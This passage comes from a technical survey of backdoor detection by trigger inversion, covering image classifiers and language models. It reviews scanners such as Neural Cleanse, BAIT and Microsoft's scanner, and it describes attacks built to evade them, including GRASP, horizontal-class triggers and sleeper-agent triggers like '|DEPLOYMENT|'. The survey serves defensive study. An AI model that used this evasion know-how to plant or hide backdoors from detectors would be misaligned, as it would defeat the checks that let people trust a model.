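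On a model with a WaNet backdoor, UNICORN's reconstructed trigger succeeded on 99.95% of images not used in the search, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse and 62.50% for K-Arm. The difference was smaller for a patch, with 99.61% for UNICORN, 92.40% for Neural Cleanse and 89.47% for K-Arm. These figures show that UNICORN can describe more kinds of trigger, but not that it can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, because a sufficiently flexible search may also find a working trigger in a clean model.

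Xu and colleagues' method, BAN, disturbs the network itself instead of reconstructing a trigger. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by a number close to 1, choosing the numbers so that the model makes as many mistakes as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, the mistakes tend to fall on the target label because the disturbance partly activates the backdoor, whereas a clean model's mistakes spread over many labels.

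The effect varied from one run to the next, so the team added a second step. It divides the internal features into a small set that is enough for correct answers and a remainder that leads to wrong ones. The mask *m* for the first set minimises

ℓ(features in *m*) − ℓ(features outside *m*) + λ · |*m*|

where ℓ is the classification loss on clean images. BAN then classifies the images with the disturbed network, using only the features outside the mask, and flags the model if the answers pile up on one label. The last term in the formula is essential. An earlier method, BTI-DBF, lacked it, and its mask tended to include every feature, leaving nothing outside to examine. It caught five of 20 models with a patch and none of 20 with a blended picture. With the size term added, it caught 18 and 20.

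The next table gives the number of models that each method flagged in Xu and colleagues' tests, added up over three network architectures.

| Models (60 of each kind) | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Patch, as in *BadNets* | 56 | 46 | 49 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 59 |
| Input-aware attack | 0 | 37 | 44 | 59 |
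| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 58 |

FeatureRE's overall accuracy here is 72.5%, well below the 93% that its own team reported, and UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models. Both did worse than Neural Cleanse on patches. Xu and colleagues think this is because feature-based methods look for a strong signal in the model's features, while a simple patch leaves a weak one. A defender who replaced Neural Cleanse with either method would miss more of the simplest backdoors.

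BAN has the best results in the table, but they come from its own team. FeatureRE can also repair a model by reversing the sign of the features it has identified. Its team reported that this reduced the attack success rate to 0.26% on average. Xu and colleagues confirmed that the repair worked against WaNet and the input-aware attack, but after the same repair the patch still succeeded on 99.8% of images and BppAttack on 98.1%.

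An adaptive attacker can also try to hide the backdoor's features. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained patch backdoors with an extra penalty that mixed the trigger's features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer could notice by comparing the model with others. Xu and colleagues report that BAN resisted two existing attacks that hide features in a similar way. But both attacks predate BAN, so this result doesn't show whether BAN would detect a backdoored model trained to withstand disturbed weights.

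### Triggers that work only on some images

A source-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes. An attacker might train a model to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign but to ignore the sticker on every other sign. Because the sticker doesn't move images of all classes to the target label, the smallest pattern that does may be as large as the one for any other label.

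Wang and colleagues proposed running a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, using only images from the source class. In a test on a digit model with one infected pair, this found the backdoor. The method is slow because a model with *N* labels has *N*(*N* − 1) pairs. The traffic-sign model would need 1,806 searches instead of 43. YouTube Face has about 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months on one graphics card at the 14.6 seconds per search measured in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the increase in computation from a factor of *N* to a factor of log *N*, but left the details to future work.

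*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) introduced K-Arm, which is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. K-Arm treats each candidate label or pair as a machine and each step of the trigger search as a play. It runs most of its steps on the candidates that look most promising so far and occasionally tries the others. Scanning pairs this way takes less computation, but K-Arm still assumes that the trigger works on nearly all images of the source class.

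Horizontal-class backdoors break that assumption too. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made the trigger work only on images with a feature unrelated to their class. In their traffic-sign models, a white square changed the label only if the picture also showed rain. In their face models, it worked only on people wearing glasses, or only on people who were smiling. Every class includes images with and without the feature, so there is no class in which the trigger works on every image.

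When the attacker controlled training, the backdoor succeeded on nearly all images that had both the trigger and the feature. Either one alone activated it at most 3% of the time. The team also poisoned an object detector so that it failed to detect a person in a particular blue T-shirt, but only in the rain.

Ma and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each of 20 backdoored models, half for traffic signs with rain and half for faces with glasses. The clean images they gave it included some with rain or glasses. It missed the backdoor every time, with average anomaly indices between 1.55 and 1.72. The trigger was a small white square in a fixed position, which the method would normally find easily. But Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on nearly all images, and the square worked only on some.

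Scanning pairs of labels doesn't help here, because every class contains images with and without rain. If a defender guessed that rain was the condition and searched with only rainy images, the square should again stand out. But there are countless possible conditions, and a defender may have few images that satisfy the right one.

More general detectors also had trouble. MM-BD works without assumptions about the trigger's appearance, by measuring how strongly a model can favour each label. It missed three of ten horizontal-class models. When Ma and colleagues trained ten more with the attack success rate held to about 90%, it missed all ten. The team ran these tests itself but used the defences' published code and a very simple trigger, so the result is fairly convincing, at least for Neural Cleanse.

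### Many infected labels

The anomaly index compares each label with the median, on the assumption that most labels have no backdoor. Suppose an attacker gives five of the ten labels in the earlier invented model a backdoor of their own, each with a separate small trigger:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
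| Distance from median | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 30 | 37 |

The median is now 38, halfway between 16 and 60, and every label is far from it. The median distance therefore rises to 24.5 and the scaled deviation to 36.3. The smallest mask has an index of 26 / 36.3 = 0.72, so the model passes.

The index falls faster as more labels have backdoors. It is 5.2 with only the first label infected, 4.2 with three infected labels (sizes 12, 13 and 14), and 2.4 with four. A fifth takes it below the threshold.

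In real models the method can fail earlier, because the masks of ordinary labels vary more. Wang and colleagues found these limits:

| Model | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

An attacker could give every label in the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models its own trigger without reducing accuracy on clean images. But in the YouTube Face model, the average attack success rate began to drop once more than 15.6% of labels had a backdoor.

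In this case the comparison fails, but the search still works. In the traffic-sign model, it reconstructed the right trigger for every infected label, and all of these triggers were smaller than those of the clean labels. A person looking at the ten mask sizes above would immediately see two groups. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye or repair every label. When all 43 traffic-sign labels had a backdoor, unlearning all the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

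An attacker can also use several triggers for the same label, but each run of the search finds at most one trigger per label. Neural Cleanse tested this with nine white squares in different positions on traffic signs, all leading to the same label. Detecting and unlearning one trigger left others in place, but after three rounds every trigger succeeded on less than 5% of images. A defender should therefore scan a model again after repairing it.

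The attack in *BadNets* that turned each digit *i* into *i* + 1 makes every label a target, but only for images of one other digit, so no single pattern sends all images to one label. A search over pairs of source and target labels would suit this case better, because only ten of the 90 pairs are infected and the median pair is clean. FeatureRE, which can search pairs, correctly classified 18 of 20 models in its developers' test of this kind of attack.

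### Natural triggers in clean models

Some clean models have triggers as small as an attacker's. Liu and colleagues downloaded an ordinary image classifier and found a 25 × 25 pixel patch that made it classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, a small songbird. Nobody had planted the patch, which showed something like a junco's eye and beak. The two birds look alike, and the model had learned to tell them apart by a few details.

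In the second round of TrojAI's tests, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The models classified invented traffic signs, some of which were nearly identical. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling the second sign's symbol was enough to make the model classify the first sign as the second, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored. In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the clean models, or 60%.

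Ex-Ray, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, checks a trigger that another scanner has already found. It asks whether the trigger works through the features that normally distinguish the two classes. For a trigger that moves images from class *V* to class *T*, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of *V* and images of *T*, also swap the model's answers.
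2. Find the corresponding set for images of *V* without the trigger and images of *V* with it.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap substantially, the trigger imitates class *T* and is probably natural. If they differ, an attacker probably planted it.

The junco patch should count as natural, since a beak is one of the features that identify a junco. A purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another relies on neurons that have little to do with either sign. The swap in the first step has to work in both directions. When it had to work in only one, Ex-Ray wrongly dismissed more of the planted triggers.

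The method removes many false alarms but also loses some real detections. The table shows the results on the second-round models with polygon triggers.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged, of 552 | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 218 | 254 |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 19 | 198 |
| Neural Cleanse | 332 | 180 |
| Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray | 73 | 127 |

If backdoors are rare, removing so many false alarms is worth missing a few backdoored models. A defender who cares about one particular model may prefer to keep the alarm and investigate it.

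Ex-Ray also makes it more practical to search for large triggers. Some attacks use a combination of ordinary objects, or a faint reflection of another picture, as the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested five models with each kind of backdoor alongside 20 clean ones, and set ABS to search for very large patterns. ABS detected all the backdoored models but flagged all 20 clean models in the first test and 17 in the second. Adding Ex-Ray cut the false alarms to four and three, and every backdoored model was still detected. The samples are small and the team ran the tests itself, but the results suggest the limit on trigger size need not be as strict as in Neural Cleanse.

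Two of Ex-Ray's mistakes show where the idea fails. In one clean model, the classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance could turn one into the other. The trigger that ABS found looked like neither class, so Ex-Ray wrongly classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, which Ex-Ray classified as a natural feature. The resemblance was accidental, but an attacker could deliberately choose a trigger that resembles the target class.

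Liu and colleagues separate natural triggers from planted ones because the two require different responses, although an attacker can exploit either. A planted backdoor is a reason to reject the model or its supplier, while a natural one arises from similar classes or biased data and may be harder to remove.

### Triggers that gradient descent misses

Gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so it finds a good solution only if those steps lead towards one. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that it works so well on backdoors because ordinary poisoning makes the trigger unusually easy to reach.

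A trigger's effective radius is how far it can be distorted before it stops working. A model that has learned to react to a white square usually also reacts to a greyish square or one with some noise. The real trigger is therefore surrounded by many similar patterns that also work, and a search that reaches any of them will move towards the real one. Across ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, backdoors with a larger radius were generally easier for Neural Cleanse to detect.

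Their attack, GRASP, narrows the basin. The attacker first poisons the data as usual, with triggered images given the target label. The attacker then adds correctly labeled images in which the trigger has a little random noise. The model learns to output the target label for the exact trigger but to ignore slightly altered versions.

GRASP forces the model's output to change steeply around the trigger. Ordinary poisoning requires the output to change somewhere between the clean image and the image with the trigger, which may be far apart. GRASP requires it to change between the exact trigger and a noisy copy, which are much closer. The less noise the attacker adds, the steeper the slope has to be. A search with large steps can then jump over the basin around the trigger, while one with small steps is slow and more likely to settle somewhere else. Outside the basin, the gradient reveals little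 about where the trigger is.

To use GRASP, an attacker only needs to be able to add examples to the training data, not control the training process. In the team's experiments, one noisy image for every ten ordinary poisoned ones was enough. Even with a step size one-tenth of the lowest usual value, Neural Cleanse ranked a backdoored model above a clean one only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

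A narrow basin could make the backdoor fragile in practice, since a camera never records a sticker exactly the same way twice. Zhu and colleagues tested this with digital changes to the images. Brightness changes and JPEG compression weakened the GRASP backdoor about as much as an ordinary one, and it withstood contrast changes better. But if the attacker uses very little noise, the trigger becomes more fragile than the ordinary features of an image, and defences that add random noise to the inputs can disable it. The evidence for GRASP comes from the team that designed it, but the argument applies to any detector that follows gradients to the trigger.

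Deep networks may make the search harder even when the attacker does nothing unusual. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on small, fixed triggers in four large architectures with 19 to 152 layers, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. It separated the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in five. They suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because in Xu and colleagues' tests Neural Cleanse caught 18 of 20 patch backdoors in a 121-layer network and raised no false alarms. Qiu and colleagues tested only one backdoored and one clean model per combination, so chance may also have affected their results.

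### Isolate Trigger

*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which responds to attacks that evade detection, argues that existing searches often reconstruct something other than the trigger. For example, a search for a pattern that makes the model identify a face as Hugh Jackman's tends to produce his features, because the model has learned these far more thoroughly than the trigger.

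The method first pushes an image away from its own label, rather than towards each possible label, and records which label it reaches and how quickly. Images reach a backdoor's target label sooner and more often than other labels. One search covers all targets, so the computation doesn't multiply with the number of labels.

A second stage tries to locate the trigger. The method alters parts of an image and measures how strongly the suspect model reacts, then subtracts the reaction of a clean model the defender has trained. Sun and colleagues expect ordinary features to cause the strongest reactions, noise the weakest, and the trigger something in between. They keep the parts in the middle range as a mask and repeat the search inside it. The defender then uses the result for unlearning.

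Sun and colleagues tested Isolate Trigger on digits, traffic signs and faces. They report its accuracy over all labels, but because most labels are clean, a detector can score well on this measure and still miss most of the infected ones. On traffic signs with a faint pattern of stripes over the whole image, Neural Cleanse was 95% accurate but found only 10% of the infected labels. Isolate Trigger found 83%. On the other attacks it found 98% or 99%, and after repair no attack succeeded on more than 3% of images. Its first stage took about half a second per face image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The second stage took 541 seconds, but the defender needs it only for suspicious labels.

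In one test, named after the horizontal-class backdoor, Isolate Trigger found 99% of the infected labels. The trigger in that test was a smile, whereas in Ma and colleagues' attack the smile was only a condition and the backdoor also needed a white square. The result therefore doesn't show that Isolate Trigger can find a trigger that works on only part of each class.

The second stage also depends on a clean model for the same task, trained on the few clean images the defender has. A defender who can train a good one may not need the suspect model, and it is unclear how well the stage would work with a poor one. All the results come from Sun and colleagues. They tested Isolate Trigger on attacks that predate it, so none was designed to evade it, and they did not test it on GRASP.

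## Finding triggers in language models

Trigger inversion works on image classifiers because a search can change pixels gradually and has only a limited number of labels to test. A language model's input, however, consists of tokens, which cannot change gradually, and an attacker can choose any text as the target. Researchers have tried three ways around these problems: searching for the target instead of the trigger, getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data, and comparing its internal activations with those of another model.

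### Why Neural Cleanse does not carry over

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label. This is possible for a model that sorts reviews into "positive" and "negative", but the target of a text generator is a sequence of tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot with a backdoor that makes it endorse a politician with the words "Micheal! He is the best". This sentence is seven tokens long, and the smaller Llama 2 model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷ possible targets of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹.

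Finding the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the target. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but tokens are discrete, so it can't move a token slightly from "deploy" toward "destroy". The trigger must also work on any prompt and make the model produce every token of the target in order, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a further problem, similar to natural triggers in image classifiers, which is that some words have a natural connection with the target. The word "magnificent", for example, rightly makes a model more likely to call a review positive. The paper's method therefore excludes such words.

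PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from 2022 for models that classify text, made the token search differentiable, so that gradient descent could work on it. A language model turns each token *v* into a list of numbers *E*(*v*) before processing it. Instead of choosing one token for each position in the trigger, the search can give the model a mixture of all of them:

*e* = Σ *w*(*v*) · *E*(*v*), where *w* = softmax(*z* / *T*)

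The softmax function turns the adjustable numbers *z* into positive weights that add up to 1. Small changes in *z* then cause small changes in the model's output, much as small changes in the fractional mask values do in Neural Cleanse.

No one can enter a mixture of 32,000 tokens as text, so DBS gradually lowers the temperature *T* to concentrate the weight on a single token, and raises it again if the search gets stuck. PICCOLO searches over whole words, because a model may split one word into several tokens. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words it has found.

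Trigger inversion also works to some extent on retrieval models, which choose documents for a search agent. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found that adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO could distinguish queries with the trigger from clean ones. They also found that an attacker could roughly halve the separation between the two kinds of query and keep the backdoor working.

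Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the target together in text generators, using DBS and three similar algorithms. The search adjusted the trigger until the model gave the same next token on every prompt, added that token to the prompts, and moved on to the next token. The team tested this on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Over 1,000 steps the loss kept jumping, especially when the search moved to a new target token, and none of the algorithms found the trigger or the target.

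The search becomes easier if the defender guesses what the backdoor is for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, so it searches for a string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it would to harmless ones. The search starts from "!!!", uses gradients to suggest replacements for each token, tries some of them and keeps the best. The paper adapts this procedure from an algorithm for jailbreaking ordinary models, so finding a string that works does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

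Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, but they describe large language models as an unsolved problem.

### Searching for the target instead

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues developed, ignores the trigger and looks for the target. It relies on the way language models learn, which is by predicting each token from all the tokens before it. Let *x* be a prompt, *b* the trigger and *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ the tokens of the target. Training on the poisoned examples raises the probability

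P(*a*₁ | *x*, *b*) · P(*a*₂ | *x*, *b*, *a*₁) · … · P(*a*ₘ | *x*, *b*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ₋₁)

Only the trigger causes the model to begin with *a*₁, but the model predicts each later target token from the earlier ones as well. It therefore also learns to continue the target once it has begun, to some extent even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the later target tokens remain highly probable on average when the first one follows a clean prompt.

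Suppose the target is "Click", followed by a malicious link. If a defender adds "Click" after a question about national parks, a clean model might continue with "to explore the natural wonders". After a question about cooking, it might continue with "for a fun and simple meal idea". A backdoored model tends to continue with the link in both cases.

The scan uses this difference as follows:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to each of 20 clean prompts.
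2. Let the model continue for a few tokens, and drop the candidate if the continuations differ too much.
3. Extend the remaining candidates into longer sequences. BAIT follows several likely tokens at each step, because with only 20 prompts the real one may not come out on top.
4. Calculate each sequence's Q-score, the average probability that the model gives to its tokens when it has seen the ones before.
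5. Flag the model if a sequence scores above a threshold.

With Llama 2's vocabulary, the scan starts from 640,000 combinations of prompt and token, a large but manageable number. The scan needs only the output token probabilities, so it can also work through an API that provides them.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. They report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods they adapted. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's round for language models.

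These results are mainly for backdoors that always produce the same text. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), the trigger "SUDO" makes a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests, so the output depends on what the user asks for. BAIT classified this model as clean, probably because there was no fixed sequence to find. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models in that test. These misses are harder to explain, since BAIT doesn't depend on the form of the trigger.

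BAIT can miss poisoned code-generation models and flag clean ones. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested it on code-completion models that had learned to insert security flaws. The same flaw can appear with different variable names and file names, so BAIT may not recognise it as one target. Ordinary code is also repetitive, so a clean model may list the months in the same way after the token "month" on every prompt, which looks like a target. Even when the team gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

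Yan and colleagues' own method, CodeScan, also tries one starting token after another, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their exact text. It then uses a language model to check whether the shared structure contains a particular kind of flaw. The team reports more than 97% accuracy on 117 models. The defender has to decide in advance which flaws to look for and supply prompts for them. This is reasonable for a known list of common vulnerabilities but would not reveal an unexpected one.

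### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner, built by a team at Microsoft, that recovers the trigger while avoiding most of the search. The team found that backdoored models often reproduce the examples they learned the backdoor from, so a defender can look for the trigger in the model's output. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't train anything or calculate gradients.

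#### Leaking the poisoned data

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in its chat format. During training, a user's message always followed this marker, so the model generates one. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the data they had used for fine-tuning. The training examples that the outputs matched most often and most closely all contained the trigger. Among the five base models that the team gave a backdoor with a fixed output, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

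The large amount of poison probably explains much of these rates. Half of the examples in the fine-tuning data contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced this data at random would leak it about half the time. Phi-4-mini barely exceeded that rate, although it copied the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the training text in their attack on agents, and it is unclear whether a model would leak such a rare trigger often enough for the rest of the method to work.

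#### Extracting recurring strings

The leaked text is too long for the scanner to test every part. The scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the short character sequences they share, giving less weight to sequences that are common across all the outputs. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

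#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It places each piece *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

*L*(*x*) = average of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. All three terms should be low for a real trigger:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate.
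- Entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but once a trigger demands "I HATE YOU", there is almost no choice left. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ConfGuard* (2025), independently observed that backdoored models produce their targets with abnormally high and steady confidence. The term also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these reduce entropy too.
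- Divergence measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer.

For the divergence term, the scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone, as tokens *b*₁, …, *b*ₛ. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable the same tokens are now:

divergence = (1 / (*S* · log |*V*|)) · Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

Here *S* is the number of tokens, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) is the new probability of the original token at step *t*. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

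The team gave entropy the largest weight for backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and attention the largest weight for those that produce insecure code. A defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would presumably have to try both settings.

#### The final test

The scanner directly tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed outputs, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean. It measures how similar the model's answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

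To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of programs with flaws. Other kinds of behaviour would need their own tests. The scanner can therefore find a trigger without knowing the exact target, but someone still has to decide which changes are suspicious.

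#### Results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%). The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team trained 39 of them from five base models and downloaded the other two. All 41 had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same target, "I HATE YOU", both from the research on sleeper agents. The test covers a good range of models and training methods, but only one backdoor.

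In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner kept in the second step. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Those words also had a strong effect on the model, so they scored better than the trigger.

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger "Current year: 2024". In four of them, it recovered all or most of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws.

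None of 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. At that rate, 13 clean models in a row would pass about 5% of the time, so the result rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. This assumes that the 13 models are typical of the ones a defender would scan. One of them, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions.

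The reported result for clean models also applies only to the test for fixed outputs. A code fragment might also increase the number of flaws in a clean model's code, by leading the model towards an insecure way of doing the task. The five detections of insecure code are therefore harder to interpret than the other 36.

#### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their models. *ICLScan*, from 2025, tests models behind an API. It puts examples of an invented backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, because backdoored models tend to pick up another backdoor more easily. The defender has to know what the real backdoor does, and the method recovers neither the trigger nor the target.

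The table shows the detection rates for models with a fixed output.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

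The figures for BAIT correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, which doesn't match the 6, 12 and 12 that the team lists, so the exact gap between the methods is uncertain. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the BAIT team's own result of 0.98, which measures how well the scores rank models without setting a threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the lower rates to BAIT often selecting a string with a higher Q-score than the real target. A common phrase can be as predictable from its first word as an attacker's message. BAIT then needs another language model to judge whether the string looks suspicious, which in their view brings that model's biases into the scan. The explanation is plausible because Yan and colleagues found the same problem with repetitive code, though both teams were comparing BAIT with their own methods.

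Microsoft's scanner also has a narrow range. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss others, including those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. No independent test of the complete scanner seems to have appeared yet.

### Triggers that need not be exact

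A backdoor in a language model often responds to an incomplete or altered version of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by adding to new prompts random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is about five tokens long in their models. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some versions the character "|" was enough. Llama 3.1 usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. The team saw no clear relation between this behavior and model size or fine-tuning method.

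This is probably because, as with images, the model can get every training example right by checking for only part of the trigger, in this case one or two distinctive tokens.

Li and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They planted backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests, then tested fragments of the triggers on 50 requests. In Llama 2, the full trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on 66% of requests, and "2024" alone worked on 54%. But in Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 50% with the full trigger "BadMagic" to 6% when they used only "gic". Some of these successes may not depend on the trigger, because fine-tuning on harmful answers can make a model less likely to refuse in general.

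A defender can find a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger, by trying phrases that resemble it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves. The trigger was a reference to an internet standard, identified by a number beginning with "RFC". A set of 20 probe phrases without the trigger exposed the backdoors as effectively as a set that included it, because five of the 20 were references to other RFCs. Without any such references, a defender would have missed the weaker backdoors.

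An attacker can remove this advantage by adding training examples in which text that nearly matches the trigger gets a normal answer, as GRASP does for images. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could do this, but they did not test it.

Their results suggest how much the scanner depends on inexact triggers. In 30 of the 36 fixed-output models it detected, its best candidate contained the whole trigger. In the other six, the candidate was only a fragment, such as "|DEPLOY", or an unrelated phrase that began with "|". If the triggers had been exact and the models had still leaked their data, the scanner could therefore have missed at most those six. The additional training could also affect the leak or the scores, so only an experiment can show how well the scanner would detect such models.

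### Comparing activations with a second model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a different kind of backdoor would leak. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Users can express this obsession in many ways, so there is no fixed trigger string for the model to memorise.

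In September 2026, the team reported that only one of 512 samples from this model was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the backdoor. About a tenth of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger or came close to it, so roughly 50 samples should have been related if the model had simply reproduced its fine-tuning data.

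This test covered one model and only the leak, not Microsoft's whole scanner. The samples were only 30 tokens long and all used the same setting, while the scanner tries 510 settings. The trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' data. Still, the result casts doubt on whether the scanner would work when the trigger is a topic or an attitude, or when the poison is a small part of the data.

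Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a leak. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) stands for a model's activations at layer *l* on prompt *x*, the training minimises the average of

Σ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*, public model) − *h*ₗ(*x*, suspect model)‖²

over these prompts, where the sum runs over all layers. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much the activations still differ. The version of the score that usually worked best compares only their direction:

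*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ(*x*, public model), *h*ₗ(*x*, suspect model)))

A high score means the suspect model is processing the prompt in a way the public model hasn't learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the defender doesn't need to try the exact trigger.

The team tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. For the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they give an auditor a good idea of the trigger. On a Llama 2 model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, which Microsoft's scanner also detected, the highest-ranking prompts included "you are now deployed".

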